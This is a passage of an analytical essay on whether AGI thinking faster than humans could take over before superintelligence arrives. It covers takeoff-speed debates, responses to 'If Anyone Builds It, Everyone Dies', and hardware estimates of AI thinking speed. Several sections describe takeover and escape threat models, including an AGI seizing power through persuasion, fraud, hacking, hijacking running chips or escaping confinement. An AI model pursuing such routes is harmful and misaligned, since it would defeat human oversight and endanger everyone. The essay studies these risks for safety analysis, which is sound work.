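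One project might also gain a decisive lead over the others. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) started from Christiano's description of the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that since industrialisation began, a 30-year technological lead has several times been enough to beat the rest of the world. One warship of the newest type could defeat a whole fleet of the old type, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had roughly a 90 percent chance against the entire world of 1910. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed shrinks from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are common in technology. He put the chance of one AI project gaining a decisive strategic advantage in such a takeoff at 30 percent or more.

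Kokotajlo later explained a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had treated a lead in ideas as if it were a lead in time. A project with 300 ideas nobody else has is three years ahead if its rivals gain 100 ideas a year. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, its rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead. By his own measure, it would need to be three years ahead. The leader can keep its lead in time only if it produces a large share of all progress itself, but in a soft takeoff most progress probably comes from elsewhere.

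The *Review* calls the original argument wrong but keeps parts of it. Kokotajlo still thinks that a short lead would be enough if somebody could hold on to it, and that a company responsible for 30 percent of the important research at the start of takeoff probably could. He also points out that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company wouldn't have to fight the US government if lobbying could give it control. In the comments he agreed that leaks and spying may not speed up as much as research does, which would help a leader keep its secrets, though he wasn't sure this would make up for the shrinking lead.

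His argument is about how fast technology changes, and it would apply even if no single mind thought faster than a human. Together with Karnofsky's, it makes the broader point that power could become uneven even in a soft takeoff. But neither argument shows that faster thinking would be the cause.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book led to a public argument about how much the danger depends on takeoff speed. In *More Was Possible*, a review in *Asterisk*, Collier (2025) objected that their case requires a fast takeoff, or at least a radical break between existing AI and the dangerous kind, and that they hardly argue for one. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity will get only one real attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Collier thinks this follows only if earlier systems can teach us almost nothing about later ones, and that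 continuous progress, even if fairly quick, should allow more than one attempt. Yudkowsky had told her in response to an earlier version of the review that he didn't believe his arguments depended on a fast takeoff.

Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He said that an intelligence explosion was "not load bearing". Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the book's fictional scenario so that the AI can't improve itself much until after it has beaten humanity. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that would kill everyone if we failed to deflect it. Years of experience with spacecraft would be useful, but we would still have only one chance.

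Harms agreed that a slow takeoff would help, since people could practise on weaker systems. But failed takeover attempts would give them no direct experience of an AGI that would succeed. He also suggested that an AI too weak to win has little reason to plot, so the first system strong enough to take over might be the first to plot seriously. Behaviour could then change abruptly even if ability rose gradually.

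In a reply below his post, Collier accepted that her wording about an intelligence explosion had been too extreme but stood by the need for a radical break. In the book's story, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and comes up with a plan to escape. One commenter answered that Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, and that they may have had the same idea but been unable to carry it out. Collier asked why, if so, what people had learned from those models wouldn't help to contain Sable.

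She also questioned whether a superintelligence with the wrong aims would necessarily be able to take over the world. The book's scenario relies on advanced biology, and the biologists she asked doubted that anyone could do that work without many rounds of slow experiments. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity alone. The outcome there would depend on how people responded with the help of their own AI.

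Much of this dispute is about certainty. Collier accepts that there is an "unacceptably high chance" that we might all die, but rejects the claim that we definitely would. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris is sympathetic to the book's title if it refers to AI built with today's techniques, but not if it refers to any superintelligence that anyone ever builds. Similarly, in the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic than many about AI takeover, but says he doesn't believe that everything will be fine as long as AI keeps improving at its present rate.

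The argument from thinking speed concludes only that a fast AGI could be dangerous, so it doesn't require the radical break that Collier finds missing from the book. Her doubts about what a takeover requires are a bigger problem for the argument. If the hard part is waiting for cells to grow, thinking a hundred times faster doesn't shorten the wait.

### Could takeoff stay soft if AGI thinks fast?

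An AGI that thinks a hundred times faster than people could also do AI research a hundred times faster, so takeoff might not stay soft. If getting from AGI to superintelligence required only thinking, and took 15 years at human speed, an AGI at 100 times human speed would do it in 55 days. That would be a hard takeoff, and the separate argument about soft takeoffs would be irrelevant.

Takeoff stays soft only if something other than thinking slows it down, such as training runs or chip factory construction. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that such delays make an extremely sudden change unlikely. An AGI trying to gain power would also face delays, and if those delays are just as long, the danger is no more sudden than the takeoff.

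For either project, with the thinking and the waiting done one after the other:

wall-clock time = thinking time at human speed ÷ effective clock speed + time spent on slow steps

The table applies this to some invented numbers. Each project needs 20 years of thinking, and they differ only in their slow steps.

| Project | At human speed | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
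| Improving AI to superintelligence, with 6 years of slow steps | 26 years | 8 years | 6.2 years | 6.0 years |
| Gaining power, with 6 months of slow steps | 20.5 years | 2.5 years | 8 months | 6 months |
| Gaining power, with 8 years of slow steps | 28 years | 10 years | 8.2 years | 8.0 years |

At human speed, the three projects take about the same time. At 100 times human speed, the thinking takes only ten weeks, so the slow steps mostly determine how long each project takes. If the slow steps in gaining power take only six months, the AGI could be in control more than five years before anyone had a superintelligence, during a takeoff that looked soft. If they take eight years, superintelligence arrives first, and people have the whole takeoff to respond. So the argument holds if the slow steps take less time in gaining power than in improving AI.

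Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on the AGI's methods. Persuasion, fraud and breaking into computers consist largely of sending messages, though people take time to answer. New weapons and robot factories need materials, experiments and repairs. The humans in Yudkowsky's story skip most of this because their tiny machines work the first time somebody mixes the vials, a step that Collier's biologists would expect to fail.

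The two projects may also overlap. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay, argues that self-improvement could well be slow. Its example is an AGI that matches the world's AI research community after 80 years of research. If that AGI adds one more year's worth of progress each year, its software improves by little more than 1 percent a year and takes over half a century to double in quality. The essay still takes seriously the risk that such an AGI would quickly monopolise industries or hack a large share of the computers on the internet. The AGI could then use the extra hardware to make itself superintelligent.

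In that scenario the danger comes first and causes the hard takeoff. Getting more chips is slow for a company that has to order them and wait, but much faster for an AGI that hijacks chips that are already running. A takeoff could therefore be soft only as long as every AGI stayed where its owners put it. *Why AI may not foom* recommends confining AGI for this reason, and argues that careful planning could keep one that isn't yet superintelligent from getting extra hardware.

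Parts of this argument can be tested. AI companies could record how much of a research project's calendar time they spend waiting for training runs and experiments. If it were very little, fast AGI would make takeoff hard, and a separate argument about soft takeoff would be unnecessary. To test how much fast thinking helps in gaining power, researchers could run war games in which both sides have the same resources and number of moves, but one side gets a week to plan each move and the other gets ten minutes. If the side with more time kept winning, the fourth premise would look strong. If extra time stopped helping after the first few hours, a thousandfold speed-up might be little better than a tenfold one. And if biological designs made entirely in simulation started to work on the first attempt in a real laboratory, one of the main slow steps in gaining power would be disappearing.

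### Speed supplies no motive

Thinking fast doesn't make a system seek power. Chess programs have examined positions far faster than people for decades, and none has resisted being shut down. The third premise needs separate evidence, which the illustrations don't provide. Karnofsky acknowledges this, asking readers to assume that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow them, and leaving the reason for later. He thinks the ability to defeat humanity is already grounds for worry, because so few other things could do it. That is a good reason to investigate an AGI's aims before running millions of copies, but it doesn't tell us what those aims will be.

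The usual argument for the premise, which Harms cites in his defence of the book, has two parts. The first is that developers can't specify what an AI will want, because they grow it rather than design it. The second is that more resources and a lower chance of being switched off will usually help an AI get what it wants, whatever that is.

Both parts are open to question. In Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace, an AI researcher who is worried about AI, nonetheless raises several doubts. Highly capable AIs may not pursue goals very strongly. If they do, the goals may not be bad, since systems trained by deep learning seem fairly good at grasping what people really mean. Seeking power may not always be useful. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also lists the difficulty of giving AI the right aims among the questions the book leaves open.

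A fast-thinking AGI could also have hostile aims simply because its owner does. An AGI that does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous to everybody else if the owner is a dictator or a criminal gang. This argument doesn't require a theory of what AIs want.

Speed affects how long a bad aim can go unnoticed. If developers review an AGI's work once a week and it runs at 100 times human speed, nearly two subjective years go by between reviews. An AGI with good aims could use that time to look for faults in its own design.

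## How fast a brain-like AGI could think

The argument from thinking speed depends on AGI thinking much faster than humans. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so we can only estimate its speed. Estimates range from about human speed to a million times faster, mostly because people compare different things. Some compare the parts of a brain with the parts of a chip, while others start from how fast today's language models produce text.

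### The 10,000-fold estimate

Even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second. A transistor, the tiny switch that chips consist of, can switch billions of times a second. Dividing one rate by the other gives Critch's factor of ten million. Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a chip would need 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike:

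1,000,000,000 operations a second ÷ 1,000 operations per spike ÷ 100 spikes a second = 10,000

On that basis, human-quality thinking could run 10,000 times faster on modern hardware.

Some readers objected that 1,000 operations is far too few. A neuron has around a thousand synapses, the connections through which it receives signals, and multiplying once for each would take far more than a thousand transistor operations. But a chip could do most of that work in parallel. To add up a thousand numbers, for example, it can add them in pairs, then keep adding the results in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they count only operations that have to wait for one another. They would be surprised if working out whether a neuron fires took well over a thousand of those.

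This defence works only for a machine with separate circuits for every neuron and connection, all running at once. Fast enough transistors exist, but nobody has arranged them like that. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the simplest version of such a machine also couldn't learn, because its rules would be part of the wiring. So the estimate is reasonable as a claim about what physics allows, but it doesn't show how fast an AGI would run on the chips that companies own.

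### Erdil's rebuttal

Those chips are mostly GPUs, which do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), Ege Erdil worked out how long a GPU takes to do something useful.

A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a single tick achieves very little. Just reaching the chip's nearest store of data takes about 30 ticks. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines a large grid of numbers with a list of others. On Nvidia's A100, the GPU Erdil used as his example, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100. A typical large model has about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication needs the result of the one before:

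100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

The model can't start on the next token early, because each token depends on all the previous ones.

A computer that takes 20 milliseconds to produce a word goes through about 20 million clock cycles in that time. A person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word, long enough for a fast neuron to fire 25 times. So although the computer's clock runs ten million times faster than a neuron fires, the computer produces words only about ten times faster than a person reads them.

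Erdil thought it made more sense to compare total computation. One common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100. Producing a token with a leading model took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so a brain could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though he expected that later AIs might. One commenter objected that the brain figure measures what goes on inside the brain, and that a chip might reach the same conclusions with much less computation.

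Erdil's 20 milliseconds is also an economic limit, since it assumes that every chip stays busy. By Erdil's numbers, an operator willing to waste most of the hardware's capacity could split the work so finely that each multiplication takes the minimum of 4.5 microseconds. The same 200 multiplications would then take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second, more than 20 times faster than his limit.

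### Why more chips mainly mean more users

To produce a token, a GPU has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, from its memory. Once it has fetched a parameter, it is more efficient to use it for thousands of users than for one. jianyuh (2026), in *token economics*, compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds with two or three thousand tokens on board. The interval depends mostly on how long the chip takes to read its whole memory once. Nvidia's Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes and reads 20,000 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 15 milliseconds. The previous two generations needed 15 to 20 milliseconds.

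Running a second copy of the model on another set of chips doubles the number of tasks that can be handled at once, but doesn't finish any of them sooner. To speed up a single task, the operator has to divide one copy among more chips, so that each chip has less of the model to read. The chips then have to exchange results after every multiplication, which also takes time.

A GPU's total speed can be much higher than the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* list one Nvidia B200 at 44,489 tokens a second in total, with each user getting 50. That is enough for nearly 900 users if the total counts only the tokens the model produces, or about 100 if it also counts the text that users send in.

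### Generation speeds in 2026

Erdil's figure is still about right for the largest models on ordinary chips. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports independent measurements of 50 to 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's flagship model. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives 78 for the largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Smaller models are faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's measurements, lists 358 tokens a second for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in June and 1,075 for the top-ranked model, Mercury 2.

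Specialised chips have increased speeds more. The American company Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate, which keep the model in memory on the chip. By August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) was getting 1,833 tokens a second from a small language model on Cerebras hardware. Two years later, OpenAI began offering selected customers its GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips in a mode called Ultrafast. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), written for Cerebras, says this mode produces up to 750 tokens a second with no loss of quality. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times its standard speed. As Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out, both figures are the company's own maximums, and OpenAI hasn't published a method showing how often customers get them.

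Cerebras (2026) claims over 4,400 tokens a second on gpt-oss-120b for its newest system, the CS-4. Each of its three chips has 44 gigabytes of memory and, by the company's figures, could read all of it in about a microsecond, compared with Rubin's 15 milliseconds. If memory were the only bottleneck, the CS-4 would produce far more than 4,400 tokens a second. Once engineers remove one delay, others limit the speed, such as the time needed to pass results between chips.

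The start-up Taalas claims the highest speed, over 17,000 tokens a second for each user, which it reaches by building the model into the chip's circuits. The model is Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was already old and small by 2026. The main drawback, according to the hardware news site CNX Software (2026), is that the chip can run only that model, apart from small adjustments. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for the company, says that the speed is real but that storing the parameters at such low precision clearly makes the answers worse.

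### Steinhardt's trade-off

In the 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted that language models in 2030 would process words about five times as fast as people think (range 0.5 to 20 times). He added that an operator who accepted a fifth of the usual throughput could raise this to 125 times human speed. In general, cutting throughput by a factor of *k* raises speed by a factor of *k*².

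The rule comes from an earlier post by Steinhardt, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* A forward pass is the computation that produces one token. Many GPUs can share each multiplication if every GPU takes one square block of the grid. A GPU is efficient only when its block is fairly large, because it then does enough arithmetic with each number it fetches. Suppose the operator ignores this:

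1. Each side of the block becomes *k* times shorter, and the system handles *k* times fewer users at once.
2. Each GPU now has *k*³ times less arithmetic to do.
3. It works at only 1/*k* of its former efficiency, so it finishes *k*² times sooner.
4. The smaller blocks need *k*² times as many GPUs.

With *k* set to 5, hardware that could run 125 copies at 5 times human speed can instead run one copy at 125 times human speed. This reduces the total to one fifth, from 625 human equivalents to 125.

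Steinhardt assumed that the network could always route messages efficiently and that almost all the work could be split up like this. He also left out a fixed delay of one or two microseconds per multiplication, which splitting the work can't remove. On a cluster of A100s, he expected each multiplication to take four or five microseconds including that delay. A model that does 160 multiplications in sequence would then take about 0.7 milliseconds per token. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the delay would remain, so the model would be only about three times faster.

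His 125-fold example stays within this limit because it starts from a much slower model. He assumed that humans think at about 500 tokens a minute, so 125 times human speed is about 1,040 tokens a second, which leaves roughly six microseconds for each of 160 multiplications. At *k* = 10, the rule gives 500 times human speed, which leaves 1.5 microseconds per multiplication, and the fixed delay takes up all of that time. The rule therefore stops working somewhere below 500 times human speed on similar clusters.

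Newer GPUs don't necessarily increase serial speed. Steinhardt's table of Nvidia chips implies that the top serial speed at full efficiency fell about twelvefold from the A100 to the H100, because arithmetic improved much more than memory. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) later used a fuller model, which includes network delays, to calculate the best speed available at each price.

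Speed is expensive, and most users may not want much more of it. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a faster version of Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Steinhardt chose a fivefold speedup partly because he expected the practical benefits of speed to tail off around there. When he tested GPT-4 in April 2023, it produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly his benchmark for humans. Astra is about six times faster than that, so flagship models have already reached the default speed he predicted for 2030.

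### Why tokens per second isn't thinking speed

Steinhardt's benchmark depends on how one counts the words in human thought. People tend to think in flashes of a few words rather than complete sentences. A study by Korba, which Steinhardt cites, measured these flashes at about 380 words a minute, equivalent to about 4,200 if written out in full. The second figure may be the fairer comparison, because language models usually write out their reasoning at some length. Using it instead of the first divides every speed-up by about 11.

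| System | Tokens per second | Speed-up if human thought runs at 380 words a minute | Speed-up at 4,200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (measured) | 54 | 6 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode (claimed maximum) | 750 | 90 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b on a CS-4 (claimed) | 4,400 | 530 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip (claimed) | 17,000 | 2,000 | 180 |

Astra can do a great deal that Llama can't do at any speed, so the bottom row doesn't show that Llama thinks faster than Astra. Larger models are usually slower. In Steinhardt's tests of one family of models, the largest was about 170 times the size of the smallest and ran 18 times slower. Extra layers add the most delay because they have to run in order, whereas more chips can share the work of a wider layer.

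In the discussion below his post, Erdil argued that computers' speed advantage over people shrinks as the work gets harder. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but a language model writes only about 20 times faster than a good typist. He pointed out that a pocket calculator would think faster than GPT-4 if raw speed were the measure.

A harder problem can also take more tokens. Artificial Analysis tested Astra at several settings, which produce tokens at nearly the same rate but let the model think for different lengths of time. At the lowest setting, Astra scores 46 on the company's intelligence index and costs $0.82 per task. At the highest, it scores 53 and costs $3.26. The price per token is the same, so Astra probably uses about four times as many tokens at the highest setting. Token use also varies between models. In September, Artificial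 Analysis (2026) found that Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a coding index while using fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

These prices also give a rough idea of how long Astra takes. Output costs $50 per million tokens, so $3.26 buys at most 65,000 tokens, which take 20 minutes to generate at Astra's measured speed. At the lowest setting, generation takes at most about five and a half minutes. Reading the input and waiting for other software add to these times. To calculate an effective clock speed, we would also need to know how long skilled people take to do the same tasks equally well, which the index doesn't include.

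METR's time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI takes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and it would have the same horizon whether it took 20 minutes or two days to do tasks that take people that long. When an agent fails half the time, someone also has to spend time noticing the failures and trying again.

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and an agent has to generate 200,000 tokens and spend half an hour running tests to do it. At 54 tokens a second, the agent finishes in about 92 minutes, five times faster than the person. At 750 tokens a second, it finishes in about 34 minutes, 14 times faster than the person. This 14-fold increase in token speed makes the whole job less than three times faster because the tests still take half an hour.

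OpenAI says a faster model could let research teams that might normally run experiments overnight complete several rounds in a working day (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode*, 2026). This is plausible, but nobody has timed it against people working without the model.

The first AGI might even be slower than a person. Another commenter on Erdil's post claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has been far faster than humans. Erdil replied that people only say AI can do a task once it beats them at a reasonable speed. In 1997, he said, a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best humans if it had orders of magnitude more time. IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so at tournament speed. Someone else doubted the example, because strong human players also use extra time very well. But if the first AGI barely fits on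 its makers' hardware, they may well accept a slow one.

### Chips built more like a brain

Brain-like AGI might not work by producing one token after another, so the speed of language models is only indirect evidence about how fast it could think. The brain's synapses both store information and do the calculating, and they all work at once, with no central processor that fetches numbers from a separate memory.

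Jacob Cannell, who has written about the hardware that brain-like AI would need, thinks the main weakness of GPUs is the separation of memory from processing. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes his figures for GPUs of around 2022, which could do up to 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes a second from memory, a ratio of roughly a thousand to one. He expects future chips to put memory beside the circuits that use it, which would bring the ratio close to one to one, as in the brain.

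Byrnes doubts that brain-like AGI needs to wait for this. He estimates that one gaming GPU could run a human-speed AGI. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and he thinks each passes on between one signal every ten seconds and one every second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. At one operation per signal, that is at most 10¹⁴ operations a second, about what the GPU can do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Byrnes relied on, allowed for up to ten times as many signals and up to 100 operations for each. The top of his ranges gives 10¹⁷ operations a second.

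Byrnes expects the real requirement to be well below his own total, because engineers could write the brain's learning algorithm directly instead of simulating neurons. He compares this to software that imitates the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce the console exactly on a 3-gigahertz computer, a thousand times faster than the original. Less exact imitations had already run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. The comparison supports Byrnes as long as people understand the brain well enough to know which details they can leave out, and so far they don't.

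Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information. The GPU he assumed could read that a hundred times a second, which he thought was probably plenty. In 2024 he raised the guess to 100 gigabytes, partly because of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the PC, and even if it did, the GPU could read it only ten times a second. He kept his overall estimate anyway because he thinks most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, which is why a friend sometimes has to jog your memory.

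Cannell thought training an AGI would take about a thousand GPUs because of the memory it needs. As Byrnes understood him, he objected that compressing a brain's knowledge into a small space would make using it take far more calculation. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 stores its knowledge compactly and still seems to do about ten times as much thinking per operation as the equivalent part of the brain. But he admitted that this relies on a very rough comparison between one pass through GPT-3 and a human thought lasting about a third of a second.

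A different argument about the brain's efficiency starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The physicist Anthony Aguirre suggested that evolution had probably got within a couple of orders of magnitude of this limit. If so, the brain could do a vast amount of computation on its 20 watts, and a chip would have difficulty matching it. Byrnes answers that a typical neural spike uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy, and he doesn't believe that a spike does millions of useful operations. Much of the energy goes into carrying a signal along a nerve fibre, which moves information without calculating anything. That seems a good reply, and it leaves open the possibility that chips could do the brain's work with much less computation than Aguirre expected.

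Byrnes estimated how much hardware an AGI would need to think at human speed. We can estimate how much faster it could think on a larger machine by dividing that machine's capacity by this requirement. According to Cerebras, the CS-4 has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

| Operations a second for human-speed thought | Highest possible speed-up on one CS-4 |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes) | 7,500 |
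| 10¹⁵ (the brain estimate Erdil used) | 750 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ (Metaculus median) | 2.5 |

The calculation assumes that the chips run at their peak, which real programs rarely get close to. At a tenth of the peak, the middle row would give a speed-up of 75. The calculation also assumes that the AGI's work divides neatly among the system's 2.7 million small processors, which nobody can check without the algorithm.

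If the three chips had to exchange signals at every step, communication delay would rule out the top row even at full efficiency. Cerebras says a message takes at least two microseconds to pass between chips. If one step in the brain lasts 10 milliseconds, the interval between a fast neuron's spikes, the chips could complete steps at most 5,000 times as fast as the brain. If a step lasts one millisecond, as some people assume, the limit is 500 times.

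### Separate circuits for every connection

Much higher speeds need something closer to the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. An AI chip engineer described one in reply to Erdil. An H100 has about 560,000 circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A machine with a separate circuit for each of the 175 billion parameters in a model like GPT-3 would need about 310,000 times as much silicon, but no calculation would have to wait for a circuit to become free.

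The engineer estimated the possible speed-up from human reaction times. A person takes about 300 milliseconds to see something and move a hand. Signals spend over 100 milliseconds of that in the nerves, which leaves the brain 187 milliseconds, enough for 187 steps at a thousand steps a second. If the new machine took ten clock cycles per step at 1 gigahertz, it would finish those steps in under two microseconds, 100,000 times faster than the brain. The engineer thought a faster clock and fewer cycles per step could make it a million times faster.

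Erdil pointed out that such a machine could be so large that signal travel time would limit its speed. If AGI needed 10¹⁵ of these circuits, they would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the machine could complete at most 300,000 steps a second, or 300 times as many as the brain. The engineer would use thousands of separate chips with optical links and place the circuits for each layer together. If each of the 187 layers had its own patch, the patches would be about 100 metres across and the limit would rise to 3,000 times the brain's rate. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances further but make the chips harder to cool.

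Heat is less of an obstacle than it seems. Another commenter calculated that a modern processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as a brain, and argued that this leaves a lot of room to run the brain's computations faster. But a chip that gives off more heat doesn't necessarily do more useful computation. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 700 watts to do what the brain does with 20. At that efficiency, one mind running at 10,000 times human speed would use 7 megawatts. A large data centre could easily supply that, but its owner would have to prefer one very fast mind to 10,000 running at human speed.

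Cost is the better reason to doubt that anyone will build the engineer's machine, as the engineer accepted. Companies earn more from slower hardware that many users share. Taalas has shown that building a model directly into silicon can work, but a model as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro would fill about 200 Taalas chips at the same density. Fixed circuits also suit brain-like AGI poorly, because it would have to keep learning. An AGI whose knowledge was part of the wiring would need new chips whenever it learned something important.

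Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists many smaller gains that engineers could combine, including terser reasoning, simpler models, custom chips and more aggressive cooling. One coding task took 1,500 milliseconds on Cerebras hardware, and Gwern wouldn't be surprised if the combined gains cut that to about 10, making an already fast system 150 times faster. Some of his ideas are much further off than others, such as running chips at 100 gigahertz in a pool of coolant, when the fastest overclocked processors have reached only about 9. Several of the gains also come from making the task easier for a machine, which might not carry over to general thought.

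### A plausible range

| Basis | Speed-up over a person |
|---|---|
| Measured: GPT-6 Astra's text output | 0.6 to 6 |
| Makers' claims: GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | 8 to 90 |
| Engineering extrapolation: Steinhardt's trade-off | 125, and at most about 500 on similar GPU clusters |
| Engineering extrapolation: brain-like AGI on a CS-4 | 2.5 to about 5,000, at peak capacity |
| Physical limit: signals crossing a machine with 10¹⁵ circuits | 300 to 3,000, depending on the layout |
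| Physical limit: transistor speed alone | 10,000 to 1 million |

The first two rows compare amounts of text, which are weak evidence of how well the systems think. The rows below them are calculations about systems nobody has run.

A tenfold to hundredfold speed-up seems the most reasonable working assumption for a mature brain-like AGI. One commenter on Erdil's post defended this range with the example of founding a company, where a person has to learn some tax law, write job adverts, compare offices and redesign the product when customers complain. The commenter expected an AGI to do each of these 10 to 100 times faster, except when it had to wait for other people. Erdil found the claim too vague to judge. If it were true, he thought the reason would be better software or more parallel work, because he didn't expect chips to give a single chain of thought much of an advantage.

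A speed-up in the thousands is possible if Byrnes is right about how little computation the brain's algorithm needs, and if that algorithm divides well among many processors. Nobody has yet found the algorithm or designed the hardware it would need for a 10,000-fold speed-up. The first AGI could easily run at about human speed or slower, since its developers would probably use any spare computing power to make it more capable. It would then get faster as they improved the software or bought better chips, perhaps within months.

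## What thinking speed can achieve, and what holds it back

A mature AGI that thinks ten to a hundred times faster than a person won't necessarily finish every task that much faster. Some problems may need a better mind rather than a faster one, and in many jobs thinking takes up only part of the time.

### The fast-thinking dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence. He argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, an idea he adapted from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarizes the argument in a stronger form, in which no speedup would let the dog beat a decent human player.

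Walsh was arguing against runaway growth in intelligence, but in the same essay he predicted that AI would surpass people within 30 or 40 years. His dog example is a good reason to doubt that faster chips will turn into AGI by themselves, since a thousand years of the wrong kind of thinking may achieve nothing. But it is a poor answer to the argument that a fast AGI would be dangerous, because that argument assumes a machine that already has human abilities. A club chess player with five hours for every move would beat plenty of people who normally beat her, though probably not the world champion.

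Everitt and colleagues point out that brain emulation also undermines the objection, since a sped-up emulation would be a fast person. They add that an AGI might develop better ways of representing problems than people have, in which case the quality of its thinking would improve too.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, thinks even a dog might learn to play decent chess if somebody could train it for thousands of years, since its neurons work much like ours and some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities. He compares the dog to Intel's 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if sped up. He says both sides are speculating until somebody simulates a dog and tries.

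The processor is a weak comparison because a 286 fails at live speech for lack of time, which isn't why a dog loses at chess. With enough memory, a 286 could transcribe a recording if you left it running for long enough. It can't keep up with live speech because the next word arrives before it has finished processing the last one.

Yampolskiy also notes that IQ tests are timed, so a faster thinker would get a higher score. Speed helps in any contest with a deadline. In a negotiation, for example, finding the right reply a day after the talks end is no better than never finding it. Speed can therefore look like greater ability when both sides have the same limited time, but it can't help a mind with a problem it would never solve, however long it had.

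### More thought about the same facts

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers the effects of speeding up an agent, its environment, or both. If both speed up by the same factor, they interact as before. People in a simulated world wouldn't notice their computer running a thousand times faster unless they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. If your slowest colleagues started answering every message immediately, you would have more information for each decision and would probably decide better, as long as you could still take it all in.

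An AGI that thinks fast in our world is in the opposite position. It has more time to think about each thing it observes, but it observes less in each hour of subjective time. Hutter expects its decisions to improve because it can reflect more. He also suspects that there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information, although he finds this much less clear. Noughts and crosses has an obvious limit, because a perfect strategy exists and a player who knows it gains nothing from thinking longer.

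Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that Archimedes was brilliant enough to discover relativity but lacked what later generations had learned. He had no algebraic notation, no calculus, no long records of the planets' movements, and no measurements of the speed of light like those from the 1880s.

Of the items on that list, notation and calculus are products of thought, and Archimedes might have invented both given a thousand subjective years. He could not have obtained the measurements by thinking, however long he had. A fast mind can do centuries' worth of human thinking quickly, but it still has to collect the observations.

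Extra time also helps only if a mind can use it. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, but that in realistic learning problems the improvement tends to level off. Nobody knows where a human-like mind would level off, since no person has worked on a problem for more than several decades.

### Amdahl's law

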